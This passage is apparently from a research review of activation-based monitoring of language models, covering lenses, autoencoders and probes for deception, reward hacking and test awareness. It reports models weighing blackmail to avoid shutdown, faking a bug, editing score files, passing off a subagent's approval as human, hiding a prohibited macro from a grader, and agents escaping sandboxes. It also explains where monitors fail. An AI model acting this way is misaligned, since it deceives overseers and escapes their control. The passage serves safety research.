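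Gurnee and colleagues made a rough inventory with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of features. After they left out features that merely promote the next token, only about 15% of the dictionary lined up with a few J-lens vectors, even at the best layer. The features that lined up least were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. This is mildly reassuring for monitoring, but the researchers caution that such dictionaries may not divide the model's representations correctly. A rare feature could also matter a great deal without changing these overall results.

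Their oracle lens, which describes activations in short phrases, explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% because they first rescaled the activations so that every direction counted equally.

The J-space also holds only a limited amount at once. The 25 or so J-lens vectors that are typically active don't each represent a separate thought. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it reached the lens's top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at any point, and one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read.

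This makes individual words harder to interpret. After "shark" alone, the lens listed "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". If a monitor finds "poison", the model may be representing poison or only something associated with it.

Words also leave the J-space quickly. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animal words were gone from the J-space after one colour. A plan could likewise disappear at the current position while attention could still retrieve it from an earlier one. In another test, the model had to think about a concept and do arithmetic while copying a sentence. At tokens where one of these was in the lens's top ten, the other was also in the top ten only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. Both usually appeared somewhere in the sentence, but someone checking a single token would probably have found only one.

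### Readable words that the model doesn't use

A word can be in the lens without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages, each in a recognizable language that the text didn't name. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question and gave the model four kinds of task:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
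| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to answer something else, such as naming a famous author | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four kinds of task. But the answers followed the swap on essentially every trial in the first two kinds and hardly changed in the other two, so the lens reading did not show whether the answer depended on that word.

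The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on the original text. The result shows only that the word "Spanish" at the positions of the question played no role in the continuation. The model could still have used the J-space elsewhere to produce it.

Position also mattered in Zahedi and colleagues' experiment. They had Gemma complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the J-lens showed "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, later, at "is". Swapping the state at the city's name made the model give the new state's capital in 92% of pairs, while the same swap at the last word did so in at most 8%. In the Dallas example, swapping "Texas" for "California" at the last word made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". By the time "Texas" was readable at the last word, the model had apparently already used the copy at "Dallas"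 to find the capital.

A word can have opposite roles at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the late middle layers made the model less likely to say it in both tasks. Removing it from the early middle layers barely affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The early representation was helping the model avoid the word. If "bribe" appeared in those layers, a monitor couldn't determine from the word alone whether the model was going to suggest a bribe or avoid suggesting one.

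Concepts mentioned in the prompt can also cause false alarms. Mentioning a concept without telling the model to think about it put the concept in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model not to think about it did so about as often. A conversation about fraud prevention would therefore probably put "fraud" in the J-space.

How much this matters depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor that only raises an alarm can use any signal that reliably accompanies deception, even one that doesn't help cause it. Explaining a model's action, or preventing it by removing a concept, requires finding the representation the model uses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of the open model Olmo 3 7B, therefore treats its J-lens readings as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses what they show.

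If a model only refined its prediction, there would be little need to check that later layers use what a monitor decodes, because each layer would start from the previous layer's estimate. If the model composed intermediate results, every reading would need a swap or a similar test. If it did both, these tests would matter most in the middle layers and less near the output, where the decoded words are mostly those the model is about to write.

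### Warning within a token and across tokens

"Early" can mean in a lower layer of the same forward pass or at an earlier token. The two differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who wants to stop a model.

If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds. In Sonnet 4.5, 17% of the model's depth separated the intermediate swaps from the answer swaps, which would take about 3 milliseconds to compute. No person can act in that time, but a program can let the pass finish, inspect all the layers and then decide whether to release the token. The early warning that refinement offers is therefore of little use, since it is a rougher version of an output available a few milliseconds later. The middle layers are useful to a monitor mainly when they contain something that the output doesn't.

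A monitor has more time to act when a warning appears several tokens before the output it concerns. When Claude writes a couplet, the rhyme is readable at the line break, half a dozen words before it is due. The model's assessment of a situation can appear even earlier, while it is reading the user's message. In a message written by Gurnee and colleagues, a user reports taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the lens showed "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. In the base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, the lens showed only words like "pain" and "feels". In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words of sympathy also tended to appear during the user's turn, and more strongly in the finished model. Assistant training seems to make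 some of the model's reactions appear earlier, which gives a monitor time to use them.

A word that appears early in the lens may stand for an option the model later rejects. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, "leverage" appeared while the model was still reading the emails, but the unmodified model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

Zahedi and colleagues measured how often a model's final answer was readable before it started writing out its reasoning. They had Gemma 3 4B answer 400 questions step by step and kept the 258 it got right. For each one, they checked whether either lens ranked the answer first anywhere in the question. As a control, they ran the same check on a plausible wrong answer.

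| Type of question | Correct answer readable before the reasoning |
|---|---|
| One fact | 89–92% |
| Two facts in sequence | 39–43% |
| Several steps of deduction or tracking | 53–63% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 5–7% |

For the first three types, the wrong answer came first at most 5% of the time. For ordering puzzles, the wrong answer came first 16 to 20% of the time, more often than the right answer, so the lenses gave no useful sign of the answer. The model presumably worked out the ordering puzzles while writing.

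A monitor that reads a model's activations may therefore get the most warning on easy questions and the least on hard ones, where the answer doesn't exist until the model has written some of the steps. We would expect this if the model combines reasoning steps internally but has a limited number of layers. Text monitors have the advantage on hard problems, because the model has to write more to solve them.

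The researchers didn't change the early answers, so they don't know whether the model used them or worked the problem out again in writing. They also knew which word to look for, and a monitor usually wouldn't.

It isn't clear how far ahead the J-lens can be used to detect a plan. Gurnee and colleagues fitted it on texts of 128 tokens, so the average includes no effects on tokens further away than that. A plan for something 500 tokens later could still appear if the model encodes it in the same directions, but the fitting doesn't favour such plans. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proposes a variant that leaves out each position's effect on itself. This variant might be better for finding plans because it includes only effects on later text.

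A monitor's reading that comes too late to stop an action can still help investigators explain it. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate unwanted behaviour after the event, including attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was representing when it acted.

### Behaviour that has become routine

Language models constantly practise continuing Spanish text and breaking lines at the right width during training. In the swap experiments, neither behaviour depended on the J-space. If this is typical of practised behaviour, a model's habits, including bad ones, are what a lens would reveal least about.

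Gurnee and colleagues investigated this by deleting J-lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 and measuring the effect on fourteen tasks. The same deletion had brought the model's accuracy on two-hop questions close to zero. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself.

Even with content removed from the widest band, the model did about as well as usual at judging sentiment and grammar, picking the odd one out, finding answers in a given text and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at translation, summarizing, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions and writing sonnets, as it did on two-hop questions. Its scores on these tasks were well below those of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. *JLence*'s cruder test on an open model did not reproduce this difference between tasks.

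The researchers describe the first group of tasks as automatic and the second as needing flexible reasoning. This division isn't entirely convincing, because they count recalling a single fact as automatic, yet performance fell on trivia questions, many of which need only one fact. MMLU also tests knowledge but lists the possible answers, so perhaps the J-space matters more for producing an answer than for recognizing one.

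There is also a risk of circularity, because Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. The lens would then miss automatic behaviour by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will involve the J-space, which the designer of a monitor would need to know.

Some of the tasks that survived are a concern for monitoring. Deciding whether a user is an expert or a beginner, or whether a situation is real or a test, is classification, much like judging sentiment. A model could in principle make such a judgement and adjust its behaviour without the J-space. The researchers accept that a misaligned behaviour might become automatic if training reinforced it often enough. Their selectivity tests used innocuous tasks, so the results show that this is possible but not how often it happens. Researchers could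 test this directly by training a model to deceive in one particular way and checking at intervals whether the deception was still readable and whether removing J-space content still disrupted it.

Training may also replace a chain of steps with a direct association, so that a model composes when a task is new and does something closer to refinement once the task is familiar. Readings alone don't reliably show whether this has happened. When Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the country containing a given city, the J-lens at the last word showed the capital no later than the country in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorized the pair. But swapping the country at the city's name still changed the answer in 98% of pairs, so the model did depend on the country.

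If a behaviour has no intermediate step that can be named, a monitor can read only the output as it forms and whatever a probe can detect. The tense experiment suggests that probes can work outside the J-space, at least for simple properties.

### What each view implies for a monitor

The same model may fit several rows of this table, depending on the task and on how often it has practised it.

| What the layers do | What a monitor could read | Where it has to look | Warning | What it would miss |
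|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine in a common format | The coming token, with one readout | Upper layers at the latest position | Milliseconds | Motives, and plans beyond the next token |
| Refine in a changing format | The coming token, with a translator for each layer | The same | Milliseconds | The same |
| Compose through results that many layers share | The names of separate steps | Middle layers at every position, before later layers have used the result | Up to many tokens, if the model stores the result early | How the named concepts relate, and concepts without a suitable token |
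| Compose through results that few layers share | Properties for which someone has trained a probe | The few layers between writing and use | Depends on when the model writes the result | Anything nobody thought to look for |
| Compose in the middle and refine near the output | Some of the steps, then the coming token | Several depths, with a different tool for each | Many tokens for some steps, milliseconds for the output | Steps that no tool decodes, and which of the readable words the model uses |
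| Follow a practised association | The output as it forms, and perhaps a probe's signal | The point where the text triggers the behaviour | Often only milliseconds | The reason for the behaviour, which the model may not represent at all |

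## Tests on lies, hidden intentions and awareness of being tested

If a model works out that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then writes "Sydney", the right answer may still be readable partway through the network. Researchers have looked for such answers since at least 2023. More recently they have used lenses, probes and other tools to look for hidden goals, cheating and unspoken suspicions of being tested. Most of these tools have found something, but it is hard to know how far a monitor could rely on them, because in most of the experiments the researchers arranged the bad behaviour beforehand.

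### True answers before false ones

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models a series of labelled examples before each question, such as reviews marked positive or negative. The labels were right in one version and wrong in another. The researchers used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. In the early layers, the predictions were about equally accurate in both versions. At a certain depth accuracy began to differ, and after wrong examples it fell from there to the output. Some attention heads in the late layers copied the wrong labels from the examples, and removing these heads reduced the drop in accuracy.

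The models weren't lying in the ordinary sense, because after a run of wrong labels, another wrong label is the most likely continuation of the text. The late layers were improving the prediction they were trained to make. Still, comparing layers added information, because the middle layers often gave the right label when the output was wrong.

A change of answer between layers would be a poor sign of lying, though, because a model also changes its answer when it corrects an early mistake. Suppose a model replaces the truth with a lie on 10 questions and replaces a wrong early guess with the right answer on another 200. A monitor that flagged every change would flag 210 answers, of which only 10 were lies. To tell the two groups apart, it would need the right answers in advance.

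In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), Campbell, Ren and Guo told Llama 2 70B to lie, then copied activations from runs in which it answered honestly into runs in which it lied. They traced the difference to five of the model's 80 layers, and found that copying the activations of 46 attention heads within those layers could make the lying model answer honestly. This is consistent with the model first working out the truth and then applying the instruction to lie. But the instruction was in the prompt, where a text monitor could have read it.

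In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The researchers' analysis suggests that it had calculated 491 while reading the question and retrieved that number later. A feature for "ends with 91", active on the original problem, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92", active on the tool's output.

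Here the model stated the true value but misreported what the tool had returned. The early copy of the answer was also at an earlier position in the text. Comparing the layers at the final position might have shown nothing unusual.

### The Jacobian lens and the blackmail test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several audits with the Jacobian lens. One uses the scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive. The model reads in company emails that the executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Besides "leverage", the lens listed "scandal" as the model read about the affair. When the model read the shutdown announcement, the lens listed "threat" and "survival". Just before the model's turn to reply, it listed "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

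The lens also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour. They chose 28 words and word fragments that indicate a test, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", all of which had reached the lens's top 20 somewhere in the six versions of the scenario. They then removed the corresponding directions from the activations at every position, across the middle and late layers, and ran each version 30 times.

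Without the removal, the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail. With the removal, it stated this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. If the removal made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in runs with the removal would be about 1 in 10,000. Thirty runs of the same prompt aren't really independent, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

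In the altered runs, the model reasoned coherently and treated the shutdown as real, which is evidence against the possibility that removing 28 directions simply damaged it. In most of these runs it still refused to blackmail, on the grounds that it is wrong. But the comparison was with an unmodified model, and removing 28 unrelated directions would be a better control. Removing directions for words like "fake" may also affect more than the model's ability to recognize a test, since a model that can't represent fakery may have trouble doubting any email.

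In this experiment, the main thing hidden was the model's tendency to blackmail. The model openly stated its suspicion that the scenario was artificial in 71% of runs, so a text monitor would have found that too. The experiment also shows that behavioural tests can be falsely reassuring. The model made no blackmail attempts in 180 runs, partly because it recognized the scenario as artificial. Even without that problem, zero attempts in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of more than 1%.

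### A fabricated bug and other audits

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a session in which the model had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. After failing, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word connected with deception. "Fake" stayed in the lens while the model went back and forth between faking a bug and trying again to find a real one.

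"Fake" is hard to explain except as a description of what the model was about to do. The meaning of "panic" is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues mention it as an emotional reaction, but "kernel panic" is also the standard term for a fatal crash of the software the model was examining.

In another session, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system they measured. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. In a third session, the model had one of its subagents approve an action and presented the approval as a human's, and the lens listed "fake" and "fraud". A monitor that checked actions could have caught the edited file without the lens. The lens adds evidence about intention, because it suggests that the model represented its action as manipulation and did not make an innocent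 mistake.

Such words are easy to misread. In a case similar to the 491 answer, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and didn't disclose the change. The lens listed "hiding" at the start of the tool call, before the wrong output had arrived, so the word can't have referred to a decision to conceal that output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the 491 case with their own tool and found signs of deception only at the misreported answer. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

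Researchers selected these case studies because the model had done something wrong or odd. To judge how useful "fake" would be as an alarm, we would also need to know how often it appears when a programmer asks for fake data to test a program.

### Models with implanted goals

Gurnee and colleagues also tested two models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, comparing each with a clean model. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by exploiting the tests that scored its work, which is called reward hacking. The team gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a checker for credit-card numbers, and forced each reply to begin with "I". At that token, words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" often appeared in the lens's top ten, but they almost never did in the clean model.

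They were already common in an earlier version of the model, which had only read invented documents about the cheats and had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Practice at cheating then made them more common, and safety training made them less common. The lens can therefore detect the effect of reading about cheating before training has rewarded the model for it. The signal was also weaker over the first 20 tokens of the model's own replies, which a monitor would read in normal use, than at the forced "I".

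The other model had learned that the automated graders used in training share certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and had learned to exploit these biases without telling users. The Jacobian lens listed "reward" or "bias" at the start of this model's replies, even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. It never listed either word for the clean model, and the logit lens didn't list them for the misaligned model.

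This is a good result for the Jacobian lens, but the researchers knew which words to look for. They also counted those words across a whole band of layers, regardless of where in the band a word appeared or what came before it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses individual neurons in open models, chosen partly by their Jacobian-lens readouts. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

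### Turning activations into sentences

A list containing "reward" and "bias" doesn't explain how the two are connected. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 produce whole sentences. Each is a pair of models made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes an explanation z of several hundred tokens. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error

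|h − R(z)|²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output.

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always giving the average activation. The researchers first trained both models on text summaries written by another Claude model, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two models had not developed a private code.

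An activation encodes a great deal about the text so far, so a verbalizer can score well on reconstruction by describing that text, even if its remarks about the model's motives are wrong. Some claims in the explanations were made up, such as the claim that a prompt included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

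Readers can't check an invented motive against the prompt as they can an invented quotation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace an explanation to a particular part of the activation and that the verbalizer may make up the thoughts one wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend confirming important findings with other methods.

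One such method is to edit the explanation. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations, turned the old and new versions back into activations and added the difference to the model at one token. This made odd answers more common, and did so more than adding a random vector, so in this setting the explanation had evidently captured something the model used. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the effect couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

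### Unspoken awareness of tests

To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognized a test without mentioning it, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer explain the activation at each. They counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 explanations indicated that the model recognized the test. A second model graded the explanations, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

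By this measure, the rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's chat service. It was 4% in coding sessions by Anthropic's staff (two of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.

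Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The measure also rose when they added a direction for test-awareness to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. This second result is weaker evidence, because the tool was describing the same activations the researchers had just altered.

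The comparison between tests and real use is the best evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it doesn't show that awareness of being tested changed the model's behavior. Some of the explanations counted as showing awareness only identified the format of a well-known benchmark, which a model could recognize and still answer honestly.

On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion. The measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand. If the suspicion were readable at 20 tokens out of 4,000, a sample of 50 would include at least one only 22% of the time. However, even the explanations for tokens right next to the open statement showed no sign of suspicion.

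Reading every token would avoid the sampling problem but take far too much computation. At 500 tokens per explanation, a 10,000-token transcript would require 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider 10,000 tokens roughly the practical limit on length, and audits often involve longer transcripts.

### Searching for a hidden motive

The team also tested whether the tool could help an automated auditor find the single motive behind a model's odd habits. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same implanted goal of pleasing biased graders. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts using the tool. Anthropic reports that it succeeded less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. When the auditor could search the training documents used to implant the goal, it did well without the tool.

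The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights had already been trained on the invented research about biased graders. When it wrote that a recipe exploited a known bias, the idea might have come from the activation or from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues believe that training brought out knowledge already in the model. The source of the knowledge may not matter for an audit if the knowledge is correct, but a monitor has to establish what the model was representing at a particular moment.

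Each of these autoencoders reads one layer, and its output depended a good deal on which layer that was. Output from one trained just below the middle of Haiku 3.5 mentioned biased graders. Output from one trained two thirds of the way up mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the reason for them. We would expect this under composition if the model identified what the graders like before selecting what to write. A monitor that reads only one layer could therefore detect a habit without detecting the reason for it.

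### Probes for deception and cheating

Probes take much less compute to run. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, using simple statements the model made when instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probe in more realistic situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

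The probe distinguished honest responses from deceptive ones with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999 in these tests. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. It had never been trained on insider trading, so it must have learned something more general than the training statements. The researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. Ordinary chat is also fairly easy to distinguish from deception, and honest conversations about fraud would be a harder test.

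Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to cheating by AI agents. Across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks, the company counted reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Its definition is broad, and includes copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests. To find a signal for cheating, the researchers used simple artificial code examples and calculated

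v = average activation for cheating − average activation for honest work.

A probe can then score any activation by its dot product with v. Goodfire checked what v represents by searching ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that cheated by hiding information in images.

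These passages are good evidence that the direction is connected with gaming a measure. They also show that it responds to reading about cheating, so a monitor might flag an agent that is only reviewing someone else's cheating. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be especially useful, and the published weights of all three models make one possible.

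### Following a probe through the text

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) follow a probe's score from token to token while a model writes its reasoning, whereas both of the probes above score an activation or a response. They tested seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and tried to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. In 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the data, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful.

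Using the probe's score at the last token alone gave a poor average AUC of 0.72. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a single reading depended heavily on which token was used. The AUC rose to 0.925 when the researchers kept the highest value that each of the probe's internal numbers had reached so far. A model's state while it reasons is therefore hard to judge from any one token, even with a probe trained to do so.

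The researchers then trained another classifier on features of the whole curve, such as its trend, its volatility and where it settled. Where the ordinary probe had scored below 0.70, this classifier scored 0.217 higher on average. Some of those probes had scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rank harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones. The probe for Gemma 4 12B scored 0.307 on one dataset, so reversing its scores would have given 0.693. A classifier trained on curves from another dataset reached 0.802, and one trained on curves from the same dataset reached 0.933. The curve therefore carried useful information, but part of the improvement came from correcting reversed rankings.

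Both methods did much worse in the cases that matter most for hidden reasoning, where the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. They caught only about 40% of these cases, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. A separate classifier supplied the harm labels, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not test deception.

### Whether change across layers helps

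| Method | Layers it reads | Use of change between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on false examples | Every layer | The finding is that accuracy falls after a certain depth |
| Jacobian-lens audits | A wide band | None, because a word counts wherever it appears in the band |
| Natural language autoencoders | One layer each | None, although different layers gave different explanations |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe | One layer | None |
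| Goodfire's cheating direction | Compares texts at the same depth | None |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues' curves | Several layers, combined by learned weights | None, because the curves follow the text |

Only the 2023 experiment depended on how a prediction changed from layer to layer, and the models in it were imitating bad examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that combining layers worked as well as, or slightly better than, a probe on a single layer. Its main benefit was avoiding the search for the best layer for each task. When Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens trajectories to detect tampered prompts, a simpler detector on one middle layer did about as well in most tests.

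These studies don't rule out a benefit from tracking how activations change from layer to layer, because they weren't designed to measure one. A fair test would give two monitors the same activations from several layers, shuffle the layer order for one of them, and compare their results on deceptive transcripts. For now, the evidence supports reading more than one layer, because different contents appear at different depths, but it gives little support to the idea that the changes between layers identify a lie.

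### Missing labels and unfamiliar settings

To measure how well a monitor detects deception, researchers need transcripts in which they know the model deceived someone. They can easily get false statements by asking for them, but it is much harder to collect cases in which a capable model deceived someone for reasons of its own. Successful deception looks like honest behaviour, and asking the model whether it deceived anyone doesn't give a reliable answer.

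Test-awareness makes this worse. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, researchers may label the transcript honest and train a probe on it as an example of good intentions. In the blackmail scenario, they would have mislabeled at least some of the 180 runs without blackmail this way.

When researchers implant a goal in a model, they know the correct label for their tests. But they often implant the goal with documents that discuss it in plain language, which may make the relevant words unusually easy to find. A goal that developed gradually from rewards might not be tied to such words. The experiments that deleted J-space content also suggest that a well-practised behaviour can run without the content the lens reads. And a probe may learn to detect traces of an artificial cue, as could have happened with Ramjee's probe on a continuous-thought model.

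A monitor also has to work on texts unlike its training data. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted wrong answers in mathematics, moving a classifier from one set of problems to another lowered its AUC by 0.187 in one direction and 0.033 in the other. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short texts had trouble with long ones, and designed new versions to handle them. Agents that work for hours produce such long texts, which are the hardest to cover with labelled examples. Training a model against a monitor can also weaken that monitor. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* found this for monitors that read written reasoning, though probes on the same models still caught most of the cheating.

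A positive finding is therefore more informative than a negative one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little."

### Rare deception and false alarms

Even a monitor that performs as well in use as in the best tests would have trouble with rare events. Suppose that 1 transcript in 10,000 contains serious deception, and a monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million transcripts:

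- 100 are deceptive, and the monitor catches 95.
- 999,900 are innocent, and the monitor flags 9,999.

It flags 10,094 transcripts in all, and 95 of them are deceptive. The precision, or the share of alarms that are correct, is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, checking all the alarms from a million transcripts would take about 840 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

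The same monitor would work very well when misbehaviour is common. If half of all runs involved cheating, which is the low end of Goodfire's range, about 99% of the monitor's alarms would be correct. This is a good reason to use activation monitors to catch reward hacking during training before relying on them to catch rare deception in ordinary use.

Companies can raise the share of alarms that are correct by checking flagged transcripts with a second monitor. If it had the same accuracy as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would keep about 90 of the 95 deceptive transcripts and only 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones, so 47% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because both monitors could misclassify the same transcript about fraud. A text monitor and a probe might overlap less than two probes would, which is one reason to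 use both.

False alarms also accumulate within a transcript. If a tool wrongly reports deception at 1 token in 1,000, and a monitor flags any transcript where the tool reports deception at one or more of 50 sampled tokens, it will flag about 5% of innocent transcripts. Reading more tokens makes the monitor more likely to catch a brief sign of deception, but also more likely to flag an innocent transcript.

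### Activation monitors in use

Companies have started to use these methods anyway, mostly alongside other methods. After using natural language autoencoders on Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used them in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro that the instructions prohibited and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The autoencoders' explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's own text never mentioned.

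By December 2026 Anthropic was also running production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has nonetheless prioritised monitoring over its earlier aim of fully explaining how models work, because it wants methods that help within about 18 months. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

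In July 2026, in one of the year's most serious incidents, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Activation monitors had no reported role. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses to read written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. A text monitor would apparently have been enough, so the incident is a stronger argument for running monitors than for using any particular kind.

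Google DeepMind has used probes in Gemini to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Detecting a user's harmful request is easier than detecting a model's hidden intention, because researchers can write many harmful requests and label them with some confidence.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues, sets out the general approach of the company's interpretability team, which had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and designing something more complicated only after these have failed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on test-awareness in Claude Sonnet, where adding a direction to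 the activations worked better than more complex techniques. By that standard, a monitor that follows a model's reasoning from layer to layer would be worth using only if it caught something that a probe on one layer misses.
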